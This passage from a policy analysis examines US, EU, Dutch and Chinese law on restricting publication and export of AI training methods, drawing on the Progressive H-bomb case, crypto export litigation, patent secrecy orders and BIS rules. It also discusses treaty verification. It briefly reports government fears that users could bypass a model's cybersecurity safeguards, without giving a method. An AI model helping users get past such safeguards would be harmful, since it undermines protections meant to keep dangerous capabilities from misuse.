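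Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not claim that a reader could build one in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many skilled people. About 26 years after the first American test, only five countries had the hydrogen bomb. Morland's supporters said that others would eventually get it anyway, and Warren replied that a delay could matter a great deal.

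The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought that case was different because the history was at least three years old, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no law had specifically authorised an injunction. He found that the Atomic Energy Act did authorise one and was not too vague. He also thought that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm, which was a test two of the justices had proposed in the earlier case.

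His main argument was what he called a "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, he would damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct him, whereas wrongly allowing it might lead to a nuclear war that nobody could undo.

This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Warren compared how bad the two mistakes would be without estimating how likely they were. A judge who reasoned this way could stop almost any publication if the government described a terrible enough outcome. Warren seems to have been uneasy. The Federation of American Scientists suggested a panel of mediators, and he offered one to the two sides, but they did not agree to use it.

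In September, while the magazine was appealing, a small newspaper called the *Press Connection* printed a letter in which another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, described much of the same design. The government then dropped the case. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit published a one-word decision, "dismissed". *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

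Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for cases about classified information. Other judges may find it persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. The case also did not test the born-secret doctrine in its most extreme form, because the government had invented and classified the hydrogen bomb long before Morland wrote about it. Warren therefore did not have to decide whether the government can make a private researcher's original idea secret, as it did with SILEX.

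### Secrecy orders on patents

The government restrains private inventors more often through secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act. The Patent Office must issue an order whenever the head of an interested agency judges that an invention should stay secret (Federal Register, 2026). Each order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for the damage an order causes them.

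The number of secrecy orders in force was 5,915 in fiscal 2020 and rose every year through 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the system, puts it at 6,543 for 2025. Most cover government-sponsored inventions. The number of new "John Doe" orders, which are imposed on private inventors, varies widely by year. There were 29 in fiscal 2021, one in 2022 and 25 in 2023, and the video gives 18 for 2025.

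Many inventions under secrecy orders are not classified. Of the 350 secrecy orders that the Defense Department sponsored in fiscal 2024, 145 concerned technology under export control and only 103 concerned classified material. Some inventions stay secret for decades. When asked in 2018, the Patent Office had no record that anyone had patented an invention it had released from secrecy that year.

The Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls the John Doe orders constitutionally suspect because they are prior restraints on private citizens. But the Federation of American Scientists (2007) found that nobody had successfully challenged one in court. One reason for the lack of challenges may be that most inventors care more about money than publishing. The government can also argue that an inventor who asks for a patent is asking for a favour and must accept the conditions, but it could not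 make that argument to a scientist who only wants to publish a paper.

Secrecy orders have one clear advantage over the born-secret rule. The government notifies the inventor in writing which invention is secret, whereas a physicist with a new idea about enrichment has to work out for herself whether she may talk about it.

### The NSA and the cryptographers

The closest precedent for restricting AI algorithms is the government's attempt to control cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. Like AI algorithms, cryptography is mostly mathematics and software. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes, employed most of the leading American experts. Banks and companies wanted better codes, and university researchers began to publish them. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a way for two people to communicate secretly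 without first meeting to agree on a key.

The following year an NSA employee, writing in a personal capacity, warned a professional society that its members might break arms export rules by presenting papers on cryptography. Those rules treated codes as munitions. In April 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two patent applications, one from George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, for a device to encrypt computer data, and one from Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle for a telephone and radio scrambler. Both orders caused protests, and the government lifted them within the year.

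In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised President Carter's science adviser that the arms rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas.

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981, a group of scientists, university officials and an NSA lawyer under the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send the agency their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers were free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would do more harm than good.

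The voluntary arrangement resembled the one Gregory Breit had organised for papers on fission in 1940. But Breit's physicists had wanted to keep their results from Germany, and hardly anyone could make money from fission. By the 1980s cryptographers were competing with one another and with foreigners, and the market for their work was growing. The arrangement also could not control software, so the government still relied on export licences for that.

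### What Bernstein and Junger decided

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper explaining it, along with its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and officials told him that Snuffle was a munition. He sued in 1995.

A federal district court in California ruled that source code is speech, and later that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. By then President Clinton had transferred control of most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, but the new rules were similar. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed with Bernstein two to one. The majority objected mainly to the procedure. Officials could refuse a licence for almost any national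 security reason and had no firm deadline for deciding, and applicants could not get a proper review in court.

That September the Ninth Circuit decided to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The rehearing never took place. The Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the case went back to the district court, which dismissed it in 2003. The appeals court left no ruling in force on whether code is speech, though Bernstein's supporters often say that his case established that it is.

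Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could send the first chapter of his textbook abroad on paper, but not an electronic version containing the controlled software. A district court ruled against him because it found that the code was mainly functional and expressed very little.

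In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision. It held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges added that a court weighing the government's reasons for restricting a program should consider what the program can do. They did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional. Because the Commerce Department had just changed the rules, the judges sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new version.

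Later courts have given more weight to what a program does. The magazine publisher Eric Corley posted a program that unlocked films on DVD, and film studios obtained a court order to remove it. In 2001 the Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld the order because it targeted what the program could do rather than its ideas. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit heard a case brought by Defense Distributed, a company that wanted to post files for printing plastic guns. Without deciding the First Amendment question, the court left the export rules in force while the case went on because it thought the danger to national security outweighed a temporary loss of speech.

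A government lawyer could use these cases to defend a rule against posting training code, but they would be much less useful for defending a rule against publishing a journal article. The order required Corley to remove his program but did not stop him from explaining in English how it worked, and a competent engineer can often rebuild a program from such an explanation.

### Could Congress make AI methods born secret?

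Suppose Congress passed a law, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, that made secret "all data" on methods that substantially reduce the computing needed to train advanced AI. A new agency could release whatever it judged safe. An engineer who had halved her company's training costs could then go to prison for describing her method to a friend at another company.

Mark and Scher, who wrote the most detailed legal study of such a scheme, *Governing AI R&D* (2025), sympathise with it. They call classifying AI research sound policy, and Aaron Scher also helped write MIRI's draft treaty. But they expect the scheme to have serious trouble in court. They think Congress would first have to pass a new law, because courts now expect Congress to authorise major new powers explicitly. A president could not simply extend the ordinary secrecy rules to research that the government neither owns nor controls.

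Mark and Scher expect judges to treat training algorithms as speech, since people write, discuss and teach them. They see model weights as different, because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an idea. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. They say the Ninth Circuit found object code unprotected in Bernstein's case, but the panel left that question open. Their distinction is still reasonable, and it is a problem for supporters of a research ban, who mostly want to stop the spread of algorithms. Mark and Scher add that company research might get somewhat less protection than university research.

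Robert Bork argued in 1971 that the First Amendment protects only political speech, which would exclude science, but judges have not adopted his view. Howard Morland, writing in 2005, thought the law already protected too little. He complained that Americans could not fully discuss nuclear policy, the only policy that had ever risked the nation's survival. People who want to debate whether a new training method is dangerous would have the same complaint about a law that made AI research secret.

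The first difficulty would be wording the law. Warren found the Atomic Energy Act clear enough, but it deals with bombs and a few materials that hardly anyone handles by accident. Thousands of people work on making AI training more efficient, and much of ordinary computer science bears on it. Congress could give the agency a numerical threshold, like the Department of Energy's threshold of one critical mass a year. For example, a method might become secret if it halved the computing needed for a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP. But developers would have to do very large runs to find out whether a method met the threshold, and by then many of their employees would know the method. Testing on smaller runs would be cheaper but would miss methods whose benefits appear only at scale.

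The Atomic Energy Act also limits its penalties to people who had reason to believe that the information would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. This protects someone who mentions a harmless fact about reactors, but the same requirement in the AI law would protect almost nobody, because any published method that makes training cheaper helps every foreign country with an AI company.

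If DeepSeek published a new training method in China, the method would fall within the American definition, and an American professor who explained it to her students might be committing a crime. The Supreme Court protected the right to receive foreign ideas in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it. Congress could exempt anything already published in other countries, but rivals would then be free to use and discuss methods that American scientists had to keep secret.

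Mark and Scher argue that classifying research restrains no one until the government goes to court to stop publication. They base this on the Pentagon Papers case, but those papers were the government's own. If a scientist may not publish her own idea until an agency releases it, she needs a licence to speak, which is what Bernstein objected to. Courts accept some licences, such as permits to use public parks, if officials follow clear standards and decide quickly, and if applicants can go to court. When officials want to suppress speech because of its content, the government must also prove its case.

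An AI law could include these safeguards, for example by giving the agency 30 days to object to a paper and requiring it to persuade a judge before stopping publication. But then the paper could be published unless the government acted, which is the reverse of born secret. The agency would also need enough experts to read a large part of the world's AI research within a month.

### Proving that a paper is dangerous

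Even a clear law with good procedures would probably have to pass Warren's test of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher consider this the largest obstacle. Everyone in Warren's courtroom knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet caused any comparable destruction. They found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction.

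A future disaster might convince judges that advanced AI is dangerous in general, but the government would still have to connect that danger to a particular paper. Publishing a method that cuts training costs by 30 percent would cause harm only if somebody used it in a large training run, the resulting system was dangerous, and its developer failed to control it. Much of the harm would also come from many small improvements combined, so it would be hard to show that any one of them was to blame.

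The government's best answer is that Warren accepted a chain of events nearly as long. Another country would have had to read Morland's article, build a hydrogen bomb over several years and then use it or threaten to. If that harm was "immediate", the harm from publishing a major advance in training methods might be too. Warren's point about mistakes that nobody can correct also applies well to superintelligence, at least if the judge believes that extinction is a real possibility. But judges who doubt his reasoning about the bomb would have even more reason to doubt it for AI, since experts disagree much more about the danger from AI than they did about the power of a hydrogen bomb.

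A trial could also spread the secret. Mark and Scher point out that prosecutors often avoid bringing cases about leaks because they might have to reveal more classified information in court. An agency can dismiss an official who leaks or take away her clearance, but it can't do either to a professor who never had a clearance. And *The Progressive*'s case shows that an injunction against one publisher achieves little if someone else can find the same information. The order lasted less than six months before the *Press Connection* made it pointless, and far more people are looking for better training methods than were looking for the secret of the hydrogen bomb.

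### Banning experiments instead of papers

The government has much more freedom to restrict what people do than what they publish. It can ban making nerve gas without banning discussion of the chemistry. Similarly, it could limit the size of training runs or require a permit for experiments on large clusters. A company might still sue, arguing that training a language model is a way of producing speech. Mark and Scher think a permit system with fair procedures could survive such a challenge.

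MIRI's draft treaty combines both kinds of restriction. American courts would probably find its ban on large experiments the easiest to accept, though even an experiment begins with writing code. They would be most sceptical of its bans on publishing and teaching. Supporters could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop Americans from training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes. But that law covered help given to particular foreign organisations and left people free to speak independently. A ban on teaching AI methods to anyone would go much further.

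The government can also keep research secret by having researchers agree to restrictions. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to let the agency review whatever he wrote about it. AI researchers could make similar promises in return for government contracts or security clearances, much as Aschenbrenner proposes. These promises would be far more likely to survive a court challenge than a born-secret law, and they would cover the people who know the most valuable methods. They would not bind people who never signed an agreement, such as a graduate student who discovered one of those methods using eight chips.

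A ban on experiments would slow her down only if it covered machines that small. If it applied only to large clusters, she could test her idea legally and publish it.

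## How export control law treats published and basic research

The student could also send her paper to a journal in London or a co-author in Beijing without the US government's permission. American export law covers much technical knowledge, but it excludes what scientists publish or intend to publish. Supporters of a research treaty would restrict publication too.

### What counts as exporting technology

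The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item. This information can be in a blueprint, a formula or a conversation.

Even when the regulations apply, an exporter often needs no licence. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and whether a listed item needs a licence depends mainly on where it is going. Anything not on the list can go to most countries without a licence. The main exceptions are exports to embargoed countries, exports to recipients on a government blacklist called the Entity List, and exports for certain uses, such as missiles or military intelligence.

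A deemed export happens without anything leaving the country. If an American company explains a controlled process to an Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle, BIS treats the conversation as an export to India. The rule covers technology and source code but not the object code that computers run, and it does not apply to permanent residents or refugees. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001) lists the ways technology could be released under the rules of that time, including letting foreigners inspect equipment and talking to them. BIS rewrote the definitions in 2016 with *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. An inspection now counts as a release only if it reveals the technology, so letting a foreign visitor see a machine is not necessarily an export.

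### What publication takes out of the rules

The regulations no longer apply at all to unclassified technology once the public can get it and share it without restriction. eCFR's *Published*, the current rule, lists libraries, open conferences and public websites as examples of where the public might get it.

The exclusion applies even before a paper is published. A scientist may send her manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers if she intends to make it public once it is accepted. The rule also lists algorithms among the things she may send. Under official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), it does not matter where she works, as long as no employer or sponsor restricts publication. An engineer at an AI company could therefore qualify. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* extends the protection to research intended for publication that no journal accepted.

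A second exclusion protects the results of fundamental research before anyone has written them up. The current definition covers research in science, engineering and mathematics, provided the researchers remain free to publish (BIS, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*). The exclusion allows a Chinese doctoral student to attend a meeting where her group discusses an unfinished experiment.

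A university can lose the exclusion by signing a contract that lets a sponsor forbid publication. The research results then come under the regulations until the restriction ends. A sponsor may still review a paper to keep its own confidential information out, or delay it briefly to protect a patent. The exclusion also does not cover the inputs to the research. If a chip company gives a professor confidential designs to work with, the designs stay controlled even though she is free to publish what she finds.

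The University of North Florida's *Exclusions & Exemptions from Export Controls* lists a separate exclusion for teaching alongside the other two. Under it, a professor can normally explain a controlled process to foreign students in a course from the university's catalogue.

Some published material remains subject to the regulations, including some encryption software and computer files that a machine tool can use directly to make a gun. BIS added the exception for guns in 2020. These exceptions matter for AI because they show that BIS can narrow the publication exclusion by amending its own regulations. But both concern files that make a computer or machine do something, and neither stops anyone from explaining the underlying idea in an article.

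### Where the exemption came from

During the Cold War, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American laboratories. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 article, traces the debate about scientific communication to the Defense Science Board's Bucy report of 1976, which called for tighter control of know-how. The dispute became much more serious in August 1982, when scientists withdrew more than a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego after the Defense Department objected to them.

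That year a National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, studied how much the Soviet Union was learning. It found that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

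- It was developing rapidly, with little time between the basic science and its application.
- It had direct military uses, or had both military and civilian uses and involved production techniques.
- Getting it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries that protected it equally well.

If we apply the panel's conditions to China instead of the Soviet Union, a method that made AI training ten times cheaper would clearly meet the first, and perhaps the next two. It would usually fail the last, because Chinese companies publish advanced training methods of their own. By the panel's reasoning, Washington should therefore leave most AI research open. A breakthrough that only one American group had made would be a harder case.

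President Reagan adopted the panel's general approach in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive made it policy to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, agencies were to use classification, and they were to decide before awarding a grant whether the project needed it. They could put no other restrictions on federally funded fundamental research, except those provided by U.S. statutes.

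That last exception is quite large. Export control rests on a statute, so the directive never fully exempted research from it. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned soon afterwards that the directive and the memorandum circulated with it contained a loophole.

### Whether the directive still stands

COGR, an association of research universities, noted in the early 2000s that nobody had revoked NSDD-189. In May 2010 the Defense Department told the military services not to restrict the results of fundamental research they funded, according to UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*. The Association of American Universities published the memorandum as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. There is no public record of any president revoking NSDD-189 since then, so it appears to still be in force in 2026.

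NSDD-189 does little to protect the most advanced AI research. The directive covers federally funded work at universities and laboratories, and separates it from the proprietary research that AI companies do. It also binds officials only as long as the president wants it to. The July 2026 ban on federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research restricts unclassified experiments through grant terms. NSDD-189 evidently did not prevent this ban, and probably would not prevent a similar condition on AI grants.

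### One training method under three arrangements

Suppose a group at an American university finds a way to train a large model with a tenth of the computing. One member is a Chinese doctoral student, and nobody in the group has accepted limits on publication.

If a research group decides to publish its work, the export rules do not apply at any stage. A student in the group can work on the method, and the professor can send drafts to a co-author in Beijing. The group can post its training code for anyone to download, unless the code contains controlled encryption.

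Suppose the professor instead emails the method to a colleague at a German company, under a contract that forbids either of them to disclose it. Because she has accepted that restriction, the method comes under the regulations and her email is an export. She probably still needs no licence, because the method is not on the control list and Germany is not under an embargo. She would need one if her colleague worked for a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List, even though she could have published the method where that laboratory could read it.

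If a company developed the method as a trade secret, the regulations would apply from the start. The company could normally explain the method to its foreign engineers without a licence, but only because BIS has not put it on the control list.

| Arrangement | Do the regulations apply? | Licence under today's list | Licence if BIS listed the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | No | None | None, unless BIS also narrowed the publication exclusion |
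| Email under a secrecy contract | Yes | Usually none, but needed for embargoed or blacklisted recipients | Depends on the recipient's country |
| Company trade secret | Yes | Usually none for foreign staff | Possibly needed for foreign staff and partners |

Listing the method would also give companies an odd incentive to publish it, because their foreign engineers would then no longer need licences. Few companies would give away a tenfold advantage to avoid paperwork, but some might publish a method that was only slightly better than their competitors'.

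### The 2025 rule on model weights

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the closest it has come to a general control on AI systems. The rule (BIS 2025) added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would have presumed against granting one for any recipient based outside the United States and 18 other places, mostly allied countries.

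The entry applied to models that took at least $10^{26}$ operations to train. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS knew of no model at the time that met all the entry's conditions. The rule also covered weights produced abroad if the developer had used chips subject to American export controls, so training in another country was not enough to avoid it.

Published weights were exempt. A developer also needed no licence to adapt a published model and keep the result private, provided the extra training took no more than $10^{25}$ operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher.

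BIS also exempted any secret model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published model. As ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, the threshold would therefore rise as developers released better open models. The rule's drafters seem to have accepted that there was no point in controlling a model when a foreign competitor could download an equally good one. But the exemption also meant that foreign developers could loosen an American control. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which American government evaluators considered probably the most capable open-weight model so far, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. If BIS had been enforcing its rule, that release could have freed some American companies' secret models from control.

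The university's method could also let developers avoid the control. Suppose a model takes $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train with ordinary methods but only $5 \times 10^{25}$ with the new one. The lower figure is below the threshold, so the developer could export the weights without a licence under 4E091. According to Mondaq, the entry also did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or other code, so the method itself could have been outside the control too.

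BIS let foreign staff use the weights in the United States without a deemed-export licence if they were regular permanent employees of companies based in the listed places. Requiring a licence for all foreign staff would have been very disruptive, because American AI companies employ many foreign researchers.

The rule never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it and promised to repeal and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The formal repeal came eighteen months later.

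### What replaced it

In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. It removed the 4E091 entry and put nothing similar in its place, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule is about chips. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best American ones but have been able to rent them in data centres in other countries, so exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and some other countries.

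BIS sets that amount at 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform $10^{24}$ operations, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. At that rate, a Chinese company could legally rent enough computing to reach the cap in about 15 days.

The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks smugglers are more likely to divert them. It exempts shipments to American companies there if the supplier files reports. Systems that only recommend products or content to customers are exempt from the data-centre control.

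American policy has not simply become stricter. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications to export certain chips. One condition in the Federal Register text limits a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to US customers, which is generous for a policy meant to keep China behind.

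BIS may also have exceeded its powers with the November rule. It had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over such services, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

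### Does any current rule cover training algorithms?

No entry on the American list covers general methods for training AI. BIS came closest in January 2020, when it used a temporary entry to control certain software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images. That entry covered one application with obvious military value and did not apply to ordinary language models.

The list does partly cover two of the four kinds of Restricted Research in the MIRI draft, chip manufacturing and chip design. Unpublished technology for developing and making advanced AI chips already needs a licence for export to many destinations. The rules restrict what engineers may send to foreigners but do not stop an American company from designing a better chip.

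BIS can also act without changing the list, as it did in June 2026 with its letter to Anthropic about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the government feared users could bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's help with certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic thought the problem was narrow and, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, publicly called the order "a misunderstanding".

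The letter relied on two powers, according to Mondaq. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence because an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access would begin to return on 1 July. BIS never published any of this in the Federal Register. The controls lasted eighteen days, which left little time for a court to examine them.

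BIS could also try using a letter to restrict an unpublished training method. The regulation on military intelligence applies to any item subject to the export rules, including trade secrets that are not on the control list. Published papers are not subject to those rules, so a letter could not restrict them. A letter might stop a company from sharing its method with foreign engineers, but only until another group published the same idea.

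### Europe and Britain

The European Union's main rule is Regulation 2021/821, which covers goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its exemptions for information "in the public domain" and for "basic scientific research" are close to those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The regulation defines basic research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts, and not primarily directed toward a specific practical aim.

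The European definition of basic research is narrower than the American one. Applied research can qualify under the American definition if the scientist is free to publish the results. Under the European definition, research with a practical aim may not qualify even if the scientist plans to publish it, and almost all research on cheaper ways to train AI has a practical aim.

The exemption for public information also has a gap, because it applies to technology that is already available and does not explicitly cover a manuscript on its way to a journal. EU rules are less strict about foreign employees, however. A company in Paris can generally explain a listed technology to a foreign engineer in its own office, and needs a licence only when the information leaves the EU.

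None of this currently affects work on training methods, because they are not on the EU's export control list. In November 2025 the EU added quantum computers, some advanced computing chips and more chipmaking equipment to the list, along with the technology needed to develop them, but it did not add algorithms for training models.

Britain kept the European exemptions after it left the EU, and began controlling much of the same quantum and chip technology in April 2024. The Export Control Act 2002 gives British scientists further protection. Ministers may not use export orders to regulate communication "in the ordinary course of scientific research" or to stop people making information public, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than it must. A minister could argue that blocking publication of a dangerous AI paper was necessary, but would have to be ready to defend that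 argument in court.

### The Dutch licence for a flu paper

The gap in the European rule became important in the Netherlands. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, made a strain of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Fouchier's group introduced three mutations and passed the virus from one ferret to another ten times, until it could infect animals in neighbouring cages.

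The virologist Ron Fouchier submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu to *Science*. In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended leaving out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The US government had paid for the research, but it could only ask the authors and the journal to comply. In March 2012 the board voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing a revised version.

The Dutch government then objected on different grounds. The EU's control list covered H5N1 and technology for developing or producing it. Officials argued that sending the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, was an export and needed a licence. Fouchier first said he would publish without one, which could have led to prosecution, but then applied under protest. The government granted the licence in late April, and the paper came out in June.

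Erasmus went to court anyway to establish that it had never needed permission. It argued that the work was basic research and the methods were already public. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem agreed with the government. The judges thought the exemptions had to be narrow because the regulation was meant to stop the spread of dangerous weapons. They thought Fouchier had a practical aim, to find out whether the virus could become transmissible through the air. They also thought he had combined known techniques in a new way, so the earlier publications did not put his results in the public domain.

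This reasoning worried other virologists. If testing whether a virus can do something counts as a practical aim, little experimental biology is basic research. The European Society for Virology complained to the European Commission, and Erasmus appealed.

In July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the 2013 ruling on procedural grounds. The court thought Erasmus had nothing left to gain from the case because it had already received its licence. The judges did not decide whether a scientist needs a licence to publish research on a listed item, and officials in another European country could still adopt the 2013 ruling's reasoning.

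Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had made a similar virus at about the same time. *Nature*, a British journal, published his paper in May 2012. The US government did not require an export licence because American law exempted the manuscript, even when it was sent to a foreign editor. Dutch officials thought that European law provided no such exemption for the comparable work.

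If the EU ever listed methods for training advanced AI, a scientist in Amsterdam might therefore need a licence to publish such a method, while a scientist in Boston would not. The Dutch case is the clearest example of a democratic government using export law to control the first publication of research it had not classified. The government approved the paper within weeks without changes, so the case shows that a government can impose such a requirement but doesn't show that the requirement works.

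### China's list of algorithms

China is the only one of these powers that controls the export of particular AI algorithms by name. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies to the list of those that need an export licence, including speech technology and methods for recommending content to users based on their data. The Trump administration was then trying to force ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. ByteDance would now need the Chinese government's permission to include its recommendation algorithm in the sale.

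These Chinese export controls protect commercially valuable products more than they prevent dangerous research. The catalogue lists particular applications, not general methods for training language models. The underlying law covers transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation, so it does not clearly apply to a scientist who posts a paper online. Chinese AI companies have continued to publish their methods and release model weights.

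More recent changes have mostly concerned other industries. A July 2025 revision of the catalogue added methods for making battery materials. That October, China announced broad controls on rare-earth technology but exempted information in the public domain and basic scientific research, much as the EU does. In November it suspended those controls for a year. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, had complied with technology export rules.

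An international agreement to restrict training methods would therefore have little existing law to build on in China or the West. Chinese and Western governments control the export of some technology, but their exemptions mostly protect the kind of open research the agreement would try to stop.

### What BIS could do without a new law

BIS could add unpublished training methods to its control list. When it created the entry for model weights in January 2025, it put the rule into effect without waiting for public comments. But it would have as much trouble defining those methods as Congress would in writing a born-secret law for AI.

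The 2018 act also requires officials to consider whether foreign countries are developing the same technology, whether a control would work, and how it would affect American research. These considerations count against controlling methods that Chinese developers are already publishing, but they favour controlling a secret that only one company has.

A new entry would mostly affect companies' own staff. Homeland Security News Wire reports that officials earlier considered barring foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. A licence requirement for training methods would revive that dispute and might affect even more people, because engineers routinely discuss methods at work. BIS could avoid much of the dispute by exempting regular employees of American and allied companies, as it did in 2025. But that exemption depended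 on where the employer was based, not on the employee's nationality, so a similar one would let Chinese researchers at American companies learn the methods.

BIS could also try to narrow the publication exclusion, as it did for gun files. An exception for training code would resemble the existing exceptions, and after *Junger* a court might uphold it because of what the code can do. An exception for papers would impose the kind of licensing that the judges in *Bernstein* found unconstitutional before their opinion was withdrawn. Agencies that fund AI research would face less legal risk if they classified sensitive projects before awarding grants, as NSDD-189 directs, but this would cover only government-funded work.

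None of these powers lets BIS stop research inside the United States. Congress would have to pass a new law to ban experiments on training methods, make private results secret, or forbid Americans to discuss them with each other. Under export law, BIS might be able to stop the engineer in San Francisco from explaining her method to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, but she could still explain it to an American at a rival company.

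## Could a ban on algorithmic research be verified?

Nuclear inspectors can weigh what they are looking for. The uranium-235 entering an enrichment plant has to match the amount leaving it. If $F$, $P$ and $W$ are the masses of feed, product and waste, and $x$ is the share of uranium-235 in each, then

$$F x_F = P x_P + W x_W$$

Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235. If it produces 100 kilograms of reactor fuel containing 4.3 percent uranium-235 and 900 kilograms of waste containing 0.3 percent, the accounts balance. If inspectors find only 6 kilograms of uranium-235, someone has to account for the missing kilogram.

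Accounts of nuclear material never balance exactly. Acton points out that every measurement has some error and that inspectors in most countries must rely on samples because they cannot check all the material. They can therefore have only statistical confidence that nothing is missing. If a plant handled 10 tonnes of uranium-235 a year and measured it to within 0.2 percent, the error alone could be 20 kilograms, not far below the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

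Inspectors could not account for algorithms as they do for nuclear material. They would not even have a starting count, since nobody knows how many methods a company has. They would have to look for signs of the research instead, such as the people who can do it, their workplaces and the computers they use.

### What Article IX would check

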